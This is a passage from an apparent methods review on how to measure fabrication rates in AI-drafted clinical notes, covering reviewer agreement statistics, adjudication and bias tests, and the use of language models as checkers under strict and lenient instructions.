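Leape, an investigator on the Harvard study and a member of the Institute's committee, defended the original figures before and after this challenge. In his 2000 article, he argued that reviewers were unlikely to find adverse events that did not exist but had certainly missed many, because hospital records leave out errors that staff conceal or fail to recognise. He therefore considered any count from records a lower bound. He conceded that the study relied on implicit judgment, and that reviewers who know a patient died may be too quick to blame the care. He wrote that errors in the two directions might have cancelled out, but that nobody knew whether they had.

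Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, criticized the new study. The patients were elderly veterans at a convenience sample of hospitals. Only 62 of them had more than one review, and only 29 had more than two. He argued that the 0.5% figure depended on about seven patients whose deaths reviewers had judged preventable. He also suspected bias, because reviewers in the Harvard study did not know what they would find, but by 2001 most physicians disliked the published numbers and had a motive to find fewer preventable deaths. He thought the new results supported the original estimate, since the 6% was close to the 8% in the Harvard study.

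Leape's points about the sample are strong, and the similarity between 6% and 8% suggests that the two groups of physicians applied "preventable" in much the same way. But two groups that both tend to overcount would also produce similar rates.

In Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), Hayward replied that the study had begun long before the Institute's report and had no hidden agenda. He agreed that quality problems were extensive and said the press had left out the paper's caveats. He also said many of the supposed errors were differences of opinion over difficult decisions about very sick patients.

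Later evidence supports lower numbers. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *‘Medical errors are the third leading cause of death’ and other statistics* (2023) describes a 2020 Yale meta-analysis that found evidence of about 22,000 preventable deaths a year, half the Institute's lower figure. Most were among people with less than three months to live.

### Why noisy reviewers inflate rare events

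Leape's hope that errors might cancel out is reasonable when about half of all cases are positive. When few cases are positive, random errors usually raise the count, even if reviewers don't tend to be harsh. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) showed this for preventable deaths using published data and simulations.

Suppose every case has a true severity, and that severity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A case counts as an event if its severity is above 2.33, which is true of about 1% of cases.

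Suppose a reviewer's rating is the true severity plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. At a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation is error, so the error has the same variance as true severity, which is 1. The variance of the ratings is 1 + 1 = 2, and their standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The threshold is still 2.33, but that is only 2.33 / 1.41 = 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. About 5% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so the reviewer reports a rate of 5% when the true rate is 1%.

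Of 1,000 cases, 10 are true events, meaning their severity is above the threshold. The reviewer rates 50 cases above the threshold, but only about 6 of them are true events. The reviewer overestimated the severity of the other 44 or so. These false positives outnumber the missed events because 990 cases could be wrongly rated above the threshold, while only 10 could be wrongly rated below it.

Averaging the ratings of three reviewers helps because their errors partly cancel. The error variance falls from 1 to 1/3, so the standard deviation of the averaged ratings is √1.33, or 1.15. The threshold is then about 2.01 standard deviations above the mean, and the reported rate is 2.2%, which is well below 5% but still more than double the true rate.

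The table repeats the calculation for other true rates and for ten reviewers.

| True rate | One reviewer | Average of three | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 12.2% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 23.3% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Relative error is larger for rarer events. Hayward and colleagues warn of substantial overestimates when the true rate is below 20% and reliability is low to moderate.

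Real reviewers of preventable deaths are less reliable than those in the model. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Hayward and colleagues put the reliability of three reviewers' average at about 0.45, which implies about 0.21 for one reviewer and 0.93 for 50. They estimate that a majority vote among three reviewers can overstate the error rate by 50% to 100% compared with a reliable measurement, which might take 50 reviewers per case. Few studies could use that many, so they recommend adjusting statistically for measurement error. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, also found that a single reviewer tended to overestimate errors and that using several improved accuracy.

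Noise in reviewers' ratings can also lower the count. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians rated the preventability of each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100. A single reviewer's reliability was only 0.14. A statistical model placed 8.4% of the deaths in a group that the researchers called possibly preventable. It estimated that a physician would rate only 25% of the deaths in that group above 50, along with 0.6% of the others. One physician using that cutoff would therefore flag about 2.6% of deaths, far below 8.4%, because they would miss many more deaths in the group than they would wrongly add.

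Kobewka and colleagues stress that only some of the deaths in this group were truly preventable, so 2.6% could still be too high. But their figures show that unreliable reviewers can undercount a category if they rarely flag anything outside it. A count is too high only when false alarms outnumber missed events. The dispute over medical errors depends on the same comparison. If Leape was right that reviewers almost never found events that did not exist, disagreements between reviewers would mostly reflect missed events, and the original estimates would be too low. If many of the reviewers' findings were differences of opinion, as Hayward said, the estimates could easily be too high.

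### What carries over to AI notes

Checking a claim against a transcript is closer to applying an explicit criterion than to judging whether a death was preventable. To check "takes lisinopril", a reader looks for a mention of the drug and can point to the line, without having to imagine how the patient would have fared with different care. The kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 from the medical-error studies therefore underestimate how well reviewers would agree on most claims in a note.

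Some parts of the task remain implicit because checkers must use their own judgment to decide whether a diagnosis goes too far beyond what the doctor said, whether an omitted detail belonged in the note, or whether an error could harm the patient. Researchers should expect lower agreement on these questions and report that agreement separately. They can also make the core question more explicit by requiring checkers to copy the words that support each claim. Two checkers who disagree can then see whether one missed a line or they read the same line differently.

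Gaps in a transcript can raise the count of fabrications, because checkers may flag true claims that the transcript is missing. Leape's argument that the count is a lower bound therefore doesn't apply, since it relies on gaps in a hospital record causing reviewers to miss errors.

Hindsight may matter less for people who check notes, since they usually do not know what happened to the patient. But checkers who see only passages that software has flagged as suspicious are in a similar position to reviewers who know that every patient died. Mixing in unflagged passages, without telling the checkers which are which, would reduce the pressure to find something wrong.

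Rare events are also overestimated when reviewers check notes for fabrications, although the size of the effect may differ. The normal distribution assumes many cases just below the threshold, whereas most claims in a note are probably either clearly supported or clearly unsupported, so fewer are borderline. Still, as in the earlier example, a small share of mistakes can inflate the rate substantially. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are fabrications, and a checker catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the sound claims. The reported rate is then about 1.9%, almost double the true rate of 1%.

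The problem is worse for per-note rates. If that checker reads a note with 28 claims and no fabrications, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^28, or about 25%.

To remove false flags, a second person can check every flagged claim. If the second checker is equally accurate and works independently, about 8 of the 9 real fabrications remain flagged, along with almost none of the false flags. The reported rate falls from 1.9% to 0.8%, which is slightly too low. This check cannot recover fabrications that the first checker missed, so the second checker also needs to read a random sample of the unflagged claims.

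## Collecting judgements from reviewers who disagree

Two careful reviewers who check the same AI-written note against the same transcript will flag some of the same claims and some different ones. As in chart review, the measured fabrication rate therefore depends on how researchers combine the reviewers' labels. Readers can judge that choice only if the researchers collect the labels in a fixed order and keep all of them.

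### The labelling procedure

The work starts with a written guideline that defines "claim" and "fabrication", lists the evidence reviewers may use, and gives a clear example and a borderline one for each label. The labels are "supported", "fabricated", "unverifiable" and "unsure". When reviewers label a claim "supported", they copy the words that support it.

The reviewers then do a pilot round, where they all label the same few notes and compare answers. Random notes make a poor pilot because they contain so few fabrications. If 2% of claims are fabricated, a set of 100 claims has about two. Researchers can add notes with planted fabrications, as long as they leave those notes out of the final rate. After the pilot, they rewrite the rules that reviewers understood differently and repeat the pilot on new notes.

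A team can revise a guideline too far. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that lists of criteria can shrink during development towards whatever people can label reliably. A team could raise agreement between reviewers by dropping every question about clinical inference, but it would then no longer measure some of the most harmful errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues want researchers to publish the criteria they considered and dropped.

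In the main round, two reviewers label every note without seeing each other's labels or any labels produced by software. An adjudicator then resolves the disagreements by a method the researchers chose in advance. The adjudicator also needs to check a random sample of the claims the reviewers agreed on, since both may have made the same mistake.

Every label is stored permanently with the reviewer's identity, the quoted evidence, the date and the guideline version. The adjudicator's decision is a new entry and does not overwrite the old ones. Anyone can then apply a different rule for combining the labels without rereading the notes. Fox and colleagues used language models as reviewers and stored each model's verdicts separately, so they could later work out what their failure rate would have been with only one model as reviewer.

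### Three rates from one table

Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 claims:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **First reviewer clears** | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Two reviewers agree on 980 of 1,000 claims, or 98%. Each flags 20 claims as fabricated, but they have only 10 of those in common. The fabrication rate is therefore 1% if both must flag a claim, 2% if the study relies on one given reviewer, and 3% if a flag from either is enough. The highest rate is three times the lowest despite the 98% agreement.

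Kappa is much lower, because chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08%:

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

### Why kappa falls when fabrications are rare

Chance agreement in this example is 96.08%, only 3.92 percentage points below perfect agreement. The 20 disagreements account for 2 of those points, or about half. If each reviewer had flagged half the claims, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 20 disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.96.

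Kappa can therefore fall without any change in the reviewers. In the next table, only the true fabrication rate changes. Both reviewers are assumed to catch 80% of fabrications, leave 96% of sound claims unflagged, and make their mistakes independently.

| True rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 91% | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
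| 1% | 92% | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

Feinstein and Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox in 1990. Because of this paradox, comparing kappas from two studies is a poor way to compare the reviewers' skill if one set of notes had many more fabrications than the other.

A low kappa still reflects a real problem with the flags. At a true rate of 1%, about 83% of each reviewer's flags are false alarms, which the other reviewer rarely repeats. A flag from one reviewer is therefore weak evidence of a fabrication, even though the reviewers are as skilled as before.

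Gwet's AC1 is an alternative coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet published in 2008. It uses a different estimate of chance agreement. If π is the average share of claims the two reviewers flag, that estimate is 2π(1 − π), which is small when almost everyone clears almost everything. For the 1,000 claims it is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92%, and AC1 is:

(0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.98

AC1 doesn't fall sharply when fabrications are rare, but it can stay high even when the reviewers never flag the same claim. If each had flagged 20 claims with no overlap, AC1 would be 0.96 and kappa slightly below zero. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct a similar case with 100 notes, 5 of them unsafe according to clinicians. One checker misses all 5, while another catches all 5 and raises 5 false alarms. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. Kappa is 0 for the first checker and 0.64 for the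 second, but AC1 is 0.95 for the first and 0.94 for the second, so AC1 ranks the checker that caught no unsafe notes slightly higher.

Positive agreement measures agreement on the flags alone. It is twice the number of claims that both reviewers flagged, divided by all the flags they made between them:

(2 × 10) / (20 + 20) = 0.50

Positive agreement of 50% means that when one reviewer flags a claim, there is a 50% chance that the other did too. This measure is easy to understand and bears directly on the fabrication rate. It doesn't correct for chance, but two reviewers who flag few claims rarely flag the same one by luck. A study that prints the four counts lets readers calculate all of these measures and the three possible rates.

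### How well clinicians agree

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, developed a method for marking doubtful sentences in AI-written medical summaries. To test it, they had two clinicians independently label sentences in 15 notes of simulated doctor-patient conversations and 16 summaries of hospital stays, all written by a language model. Their published counts give these results:

| | Conversation notes | Hospital summaries |
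|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians flagged | 24 | 4 |
| Only one flagged | 12 | 10 |
| Neither flagged | 429 | 214 |
| Raw agreement | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| AC1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Positive agreement | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Rate if both must flag | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Rate if either may flag | 7.7% | 6.1% |

The choice of rule changes the rate by half for the conversation notes and more than triples it for the hospital summaries. The larger effect is barely visible in raw agreement and AC1. The clinicians may have found the hospital summaries harder because they had more to search. In the full collections, the source records averaged 115 sentences, compared with 52 for the conversations. But the sample is so small that kappa for the hospital summaries would have been 0.58 if the second clinician had also flagged just two of the sentences that only the first one flagged.

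The clinicians also disagreed about whole documents. They agreed on whether a text contained any hallucination for 14 of the 15 conversation notes but only 10 of the 16 hospital summaries.

One table in the same paper gives a much higher figure for agreement between the clinicians on hallucinations, an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99. For two reviewers, F1 equals positive agreement, but the "positive" label in that table is "supported". Since about 95% of the sentences were supported, the figure mostly reflects agreement on supported sentences rather than on hallucinations. Bedi and colleagues point this out and publish the counts for errors separately.

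Agreement is lower when clinicians see only suspicious passages. For the 2026 preprint *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians' agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.24. If the clinicians answered yes or no, two of them agreed on at most 62% of the items on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a similar result from 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists with the same guidelines and transcripts had only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful.

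These figures are consistent with the high agreement in *CARE*, because most sentences in a note are easy to judge and a set of flagged errors leaves those out. But if clinicians can't agree on which flags are genuine, a single clinician's verdicts on them can't be used as ground truth.

Some researchers ask reviewers to score the whole note instead of marking individual errors. They often use the PDQI-9, a questionnaire on which a reader rates a note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and succinctness. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, tested it on emergency department notes written with and without the help of human scribes. Fox and colleagues report that two ratings of the same note had a correlation of 0.07 across 220 notes, so one reader's score was almost no help in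 predicting the other's. With that many notes, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.2.

Correlation, much like kappa, will be low if all the notes are about equally good, which could explain some of the result. However, Walker and colleagues also found that the scale could not separate good notes from poor ones, although this second test was small.

Weiner and colleagues, who used the scale in their 2024 study of clinicians' notes, cite earlier evidence that it is valid and reliable. But they dropped the item "useful" because they could not settle what its definition, "extremely relevant", required of a note. The scale is still in use, and 30 raters used a modified version in the Veterans Health Administration's test of 11 AI scribes. Researchers at Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe, concluded that newer scales also have low reliability, according to Fierce Healthcare's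 *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality*. Suki is working on a replacement, so it has a reason to find fault with the others.

Even a reliable overall score can't be converted into a fabrication rate, because a rater who gives a note 3 out of 5 for accuracy may have found one invented allergy or several trivial errors.

### Slips, vague rules and real ambiguity

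Reviewers disagree for different reasons, and each needs its own remedy. Sometimes one reviewer has missed something, such as the patient's only mention of lisinopril in a long transcript. Sometimes the guideline is vague about what counts as support, such as whether "alert, in no acute distress" needs any evidence beyond the patient talking normally. Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous. If a patient says of her tablets "I've stopped them, mostly", two reviewers who follow the same rule can disagree on whether the note may say that she stopped.

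To find out why two reviewers disagree, researchers can show each one the line the other quoted, without asking them to agree. A reviewer who made a slip will usually correct it at once. If both accept what the line says but appeal to different rules, the guideline caused the disagreement. If they apply the same rule and still read the words differently, the disagreement is real. It also helps to have reviewers relabel some claims a few weeks later, because a reviewer is unlikely to repeat a random slip but will probably interpret a vague rule the same way again.

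When reviewers disagree because one of them slipped, it helps to have a second person check the labels, shorten the sessions and provide a searchable transcript. Retraining does little, because the reviewer already knows the rule. When the rule is vague, researchers should rewrite it with examples and apply it to every similar claim, including those on which the reviewers happened to agree. When a claim is truly ambiguous, researchers should keep both labels and report how much the rate depends on them, because forcing a decision would produce a tidier number but hide the ambiguity the reviewers found.

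Suppose an adjudicator sorts the 20 disputed claims in the two-reviewer table. Eight are fabrications that one reviewer missed, and 6 are supported claims that one reviewer flagged because they overlooked the support. Another 4 were disputed because a rule was vague, and 3 of those count as fabrications under the rewritten rule. The last 2 are ambiguous. If the 10 claims that both reviewers flagged are all fabrications, the total is 10 + 8 + 3 = 21, a rate of 2.1%. Including the ambiguous claims raises the total to 23 and the rate to 2.3%.

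That figure still assumes that every fabrication was flagged by at least one reviewer. If the adjudicator reads a random 194 (one in five) of the 970 claims that both reviewers cleared and finds 1 fabrication, the best estimate is that the 970 contain 5, which raises the rate to 2.6% or 2.8%. This estimate is rough, since the 970 claims could contain anywhere from 1 to about 25 fabrications. The overlap between the reviewers' flags offers another way to estimate what both missed. An adjudicator who read only the disputed claims could not report a rate above 3%, however many fabrications both reviewers had missed.

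### Combining the labels

The simplest rule is a majority vote among three or more reviewers. It works well against random slips, since two people seldom make the same one, but badly for fabrications that are hard to notice. If each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of spotting a fabrication, at least one will flag it 78% of the time, but a majority will flag it only 35% of the time, because a reviewer who spots it alone is outvoted.

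Labelled datasets combine reviewers' judgements by different rules, and users sometimes don't notice. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard sets of news summaries. In one, a summary counts as consistent with its article only if all three experts gave it the top score, so a single doubtful expert can make it count as inconsistent. In the other, two out of three experts decide each sentence, so one expert's doubt is not enough.

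A checker scored against a majority label can also look better than the reviewers who supplied the label. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians judged AI answers to 79 questions about patients' records. A language model matched their majority verdict 96.2% of the time (kappa 0.911), well above the physicians' agreement with one another. Voting accounts for part of such a gap. If each physician is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, two of them will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. A fourth, equally accurate physician would match the majority of the other three on 88%, because voting removes most of their individual errors.

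In expert adjudication, one expert decides the disputed claims, replacing the vote. This suits questions that need clinical knowledge, and an expert with time to study 20 disputed claims can be more thorough than someone reading 1,000. But the fabrication rate then depends on that expert's standard. A second expert can rule on some of the same claims to show how much the rate would change. The two need to work independently because, as with chart reviewers, conferring first would mostly make them agree with each other.

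Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, used two kinds of adjudicator to review chatbot answers to medical questions. Because there was no visit to check against, reviewers compared each statement with medical knowledge rather than a transcript. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first labelled the answers section by section. Cecil and Freedman then assembled 834 doubtful sections, including 402 on which the first reviewers had disagreed and 389 in which only a language model had found fault. Medical experts judged every one of these sections from their training and experience, and fact-checkers separately looked for published evidence.

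In about 70% of comparisons within this set, a first reviewer had cleared a section that the medical expert considered wrong, while the reverse happened in under 3%. The language model could not replace human reviewers either, since it had cleared 173 sections that the medical experts considered wrong.

The adjudicators disagreed too. The medical experts found errors in 84% of the sections and the fact-checkers in 75%, and the two groups gave the same answer for 73%. Where two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance, was only 0.05. This is the prevalence effect again, with alpha low because errors were so common. Both experts found an error in 90 of the 114 sections, and both found none in only 2. Where two fact-checkers reviewed the same section, they agreed 67% of the time.

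Cecil and Freedman conclude that adjudication finds more errors but remains a matter of judgment. Their results support this, although the number of errors may be too high because nearly all the sections the adjudicators saw were already suspected of containing errors.

For visit notes, a clinician could judge whether each disputed claim is a fair account of the visit, while a trained reader without clinical duties looks for a supporting line in the transcript. Claims that neither accepts are the clearest fabrications. Those that only the clinician accepts are likely to be inferences or standard phrases, which researchers can report separately.

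### Showing reviewers a model's reasons

A language model can search all of a long transcript without fatigue, so it can flag possible fabrications that reviewers missed. Atasoy and colleagues tried this with the news summaries. Two models checked each summary, quoted any words they flagged as unsupported and gave a reason. When the models and the original human label did not all agree, two of the researchers decided the case after reading the label and both models' explanations. They reviewed 141 such cases.

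When the two models gave the same label and it differed from the original, the adjudicators chose the models' label in 71% of cases in one set and 87% in the other. Atasoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the original labels contain mistakes and that benchmarks underrate the models. They may be right, since people who label a summary once do miss things.

But the adjudicators agreed with the models much more often when the models flagged a summary than when they passed one. When both models flagged a summary that the original label had passed, the adjudicators upheld the flag in 43 of 44 cases. When both models passed a summary that the original label had flagged, the adjudicators agreed in 27 of 40. The flags may usually have been right, or the adjudicators may have been anchored, meaning that they judged each case by the first answer they saw. A quoted phrase with a fluent reason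 attached is hard to disregard. The study can't separate these two possibilities because nobody judged the same cases without seeing the models' reasons. When the adjudicators remained divided, the models' own labels also counted in the deciding vote, which tilts the final labels towards the models under test.

Anchoring can be strong even among experts. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

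Researchers can use a model to find fabrications that reviewers missed and still measure how it influences the reviewers. Reviewers first label each claim unaided and save the label. They then see the model's reason for flagging a claim and may change their minds, and the researchers keep both labels. In the two-reviewer example, suppose a model flags 40 of the 970 claims that both reviewers cleared, and the reviewers now agree that 12 of them are fabricated. The second labels alone can't show whether the reviewers had missed 12 fabrications, which would add 1.2 percentage points to the rate, or were persuaded to change labels that were correct.

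### Testing for acquiescence

Reviewers may say yes to whatever a questioner proposes, a tendency called acquiescence. One way to check for this is to add foils, which are items that reviewers should reject. If reviewers uphold 12 of 40 real objections and also 12 of 40 equally fluent objections to claims known to be sound, the model's reasons have probably persuaded them without giving them any useful information. If they uphold none of the objections to sound claims, the 12 real objections they upheld should count.

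Fox and colleagues used foils when they asked two clinicians to check their list of errors. One clinician, an author of the study, saw 21 errors that the models had confirmed and 9 that they had rejected. The other, who had no part in the study, saw 12 confirmed and 4 rejected errors. Neither knew which were which. Together they upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors but also all 13 rejected ones, so their agreement with the models on the confirmed errors is weaker support for the models' work than it looks.

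The result is hard to interpret because these foils were not known to be sound. The models had instructions to reject anything they could defensibly reject, and the researchers picked foils that the models had rated as important. Many were probably real faults that a strict standard excluded. The clinicians may have applied a broader standard, as Fox and colleagues suggest, or they may have accepted almost anything on the list. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the second explanation, since the two clinicians rejected only 1 item in 46.

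Foils that object to statements the transcript clearly supports would give a sharper test. If a reviewer rejects all 30 such foils, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on how often that reviewer accepts false accusations. The foils have to be as plausible as the real candidates, because a reviewer can reject an absurd objection without checking the transcript. For example, a foil could claim that the patient never mentioned lisinopril when she called it by its brand name, Zestril. This would test whether the reviewer checks the transcript before agreeing.

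Reviewers can also err in the other direction and accept claims out of habit, particularly after hundreds of sound ones in a row. Researchers can detect this in the same way, by planting fabrications. They should scatter both kinds of test item through the whole review, since reviewers may become less careful as it goes on. All test items should be removed before the rate is calculated.

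## Using language models as checkers

A language model can check far more notes than a team of clinicians has time to read. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls, less than a dollar a note, to have models search 565 AI-drafted notes for errors and review the results. One of the clinicians who checked a sample of those results needed 44 minutes for 16 items. But models make mistakes too, and the error rate they find in the notes depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

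### What each stage can miss

Most automated checks have four stages. A model splits the note into claims, finds the relevant evidence in the reference record, and judges whether the evidence supports each claim. A second model, or a second request to the same one, then reviews the claims that failed.

If the first stage leaves out a fabrication, no later stage will check it. This can easily happen when a claim is false because of where it appears in the note. In one note that Fox and colleagues examined, a temperature of 37°C that the patient had taken at home appeared among the clinic's measurements as an impossible 13.7°C. A model that extracts "temperature 13.7°C" keeps the wrong number but loses the false claim that the clinic measured it.

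The search for evidence matters most when the reference record is a long chart, because the judging model receives only the passages the search returns. If the search misses the one line about lisinopril, a true claim about the drug looks fabricated. A claim that is no longer true looks supported if the search returns a line from three years ago. A visit transcript is usually short enough to give the model in full, as Fox and colleagues did.

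A model may read some parts of a transcript more carefully than others. Fox and colleagues tested for this and found no sign that their models overlooked errors deep in a transcript. However, the suspected errors that remained after the final review came from slightly earlier in the notes than the full set. Different kinds of error occur in different parts of a note, which may explain the difference.

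The judging model can miss an invented detail because it fits the rest of the visit, or wrongly flag "lisinopril" because the patient said "Zestril", a brand name for the same drug. The final review removes some of these false flags but also some correct ones.

These losses compound. Suppose the first stage extracts 95% of fabricated claims, the judge flags 85% of those, and the review upholds 80% of the correct flags. The process then catches about 65% of fabrications (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80). Researchers who test only the judging stage would overestimate how many fabrications the process catches.

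### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

Fox and colleagues searched the notes for kinds of error instead of checking a list of claims. They had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read each note 12 times. In eleven of the passes it looked for one kind of error each, such as a wrong dose or an invented date, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. The researchers had generated the notes by running 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes.

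The 12 passes produced 13,678 candidate errors. The same model rated their importance, and 7,780 dropped out at this point without further checking. Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then reviewed each of the remaining 5,898 with the full note and transcript in view. They were told to refute a candidate if they could defensibly do so, and to refute it when uncertain.

Both models upheld 423 candidates and both rejected 4,663. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the other 812 and upheld 195. That left 618 verified failures, about one in ten candidates. They appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, which gives the headline rate of 31.3%.

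This is a rate for errors of every kind:

| Kind of failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, such as a changed dose or a denial of something the patient reported | 207 | 33.5% |
| Addition | 181 | 29.3% |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% |
| Misplaced or irrelevant text | 46 | 7.4% |
| Not classified | 41 | 6.6% |

The first two groups make up 388 of the 618 failures (63%), and most of those are fabrications under the definition used here. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Another note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream.

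The share of notes with a fabrication is harder to work out. Omissions affected 87 notes, so the other 90 flagged notes had only other kinds of failures. The share of notes with some failure besides an omission is therefore between 15.9% and 31.3%. The share with a fabrication could be somewhat lower, since a few notes may have had only misplaced or unclassified text.

Models also graded the failures for severity and classified 77% as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The earlier stages had already removed most minor errors, so this figure doesn't apply to all scribe errors.

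### Telephone visits and missing records

The clearest fabrications came from telephone consultations. In ten of them, notes from two of the three products presented the patient's account as the findings of a physical examination. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section that described the rash.

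The models counted 42 such failures, which came from about 13 distinct errors. The problem appeared in ten consultations, but Fox and colleagues don't give a rate for telephone visits because they had no reliable list of which other consultations took place remotely.

Other fabrications may partly reflect how the researchers ran the test. They gave the products no patient record, so a scribe had no source to check for a name, a sex or the date of the visit, beyond what its own software supplied. The notes often contained these details anyway. One note described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". When a patient said pain had started "yesterday", the note gave a calendar date based on the day the researchers played the recording.

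Many clinics connect the scribe to the patient's record, which would prevent some of these errors. To see how much they mattered, Fox and colleagues recalculated the rate without them:

| Failures counted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|
| All 618 | 31.3% |
| Without 93 invented names and sexes | 27.3% |
| Also without 44 invented dates | 24.8% |

The last figure is not an estimate of how a connected scribe would perform. A record might fail to prevent some invented names but prevent other errors, such as a wrong drug. It could also introduce new errors when it conflicts with what the patient says, a possibility this study could not test.

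The recalculation also changes which product looks worst. The highest rate falls from 42.3% to 30.3%, while the second highest falls from 40.4% to 31.9%. Neither gap is large enough to rank the two products, but a buyer who saw only the original rates could easily conclude that the first product was worse.

### Changing only the instruction

To measure the effect of the strict instruction, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the reviewed candidates again, with the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction. These candidates came from a sample of 115 notes, balanced by product and source. Under the lenient instruction, the model was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

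The table also shows what either model would have reported alone under the strict instruction.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Share upheld | Notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

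Switching the same model from the strict instruction to the lenient one raised the share of candidate failures it upheld by almost 70 percentage points. The model reversed 902 rejections and withdrew none of the failures it had upheld before. The share of notes with at least one upheld failure rose from about a quarter to almost all.

The choice of model also mattered. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Combining them with GPT-5.4 in a panel did not produce a rate in the middle, because GPT-5.4 sided with Claude Opus 5 in about two thirds of the panel's splits across the full study. The panel's rate was almost entirely that of its harshest member, even though a panel of three models can sound more neutral than a single model.

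The instruction also affects which kinds of fabrication are counted. In the full study, the strict reviewers upheld 32.2% of candidates about wrong doses or values and 24.6% of those about invented content, but only 8.0% of those about history written up as an examination and 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite. A wrong dose is easy to confirm from the transcript, while an invented examination is easier to excuse because the instruction told the models to reject anything that was a normal documentation convention or a justified inference. The published count may therefore be especially low for invented examinations, the kind of fabrication that scribes produced on telephone calls.

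Models that check other kinds of text depend on their instructions in a similar way. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) used 900 answers that language models gave to general-knowledge questions. A person had labelled an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false detail. Seven model checkers then labelled the same answers. Under some prompts they judged whether the reference supported the whole answer, and under others they judged whether the answer was factually wrong.

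The first question led checkers to penalise correct answers that added a true detail missing from the short reference. For most combinations of checker and answering model, the second question brought the checker's labels closer to the person's and reduced the excess of false alarms.

When the reference record is audio, it may be impossible to verify a claim in the visit note such as "lungs clear". The model's prompt therefore needs to include an "unverifiable" label, just as a human reviewer's guidelines do.

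### Why neither end is the true rate

The two instructions use partly different definitions of an error, so 27.8% and 96.5% are not lower and upper limits on a single true rate. The strict instruction excludes clinically immaterial errors, while the lenient one includes minor errors and poor documentation practice. A note with one trivial invented detail should count under the lenient definition but not the strict one, even if both reviewers are perfect.

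The instructions also differ in what to do when the evidence is unclear. Reviewers will miss real errors if they reject every doubtful candidate, and raise false alarms if they uphold arguable ones. Fox and colleagues changed the definition and the treatment of doubt together, so their experiment can't show how much of the 70 points came from each. Varying them separately would show whether reviewers using the two standards disagree mostly about what counts as an error or about what happened in the visit.

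Neither figure covers errors that the first 12 passes missed or the 7,780 candidates dropped as unimportant. Some of those candidates may be harmless fabrications, which would still count in a fabrication rate. The notes also had no outside answer key, so nobody can say which standard was more accurate.

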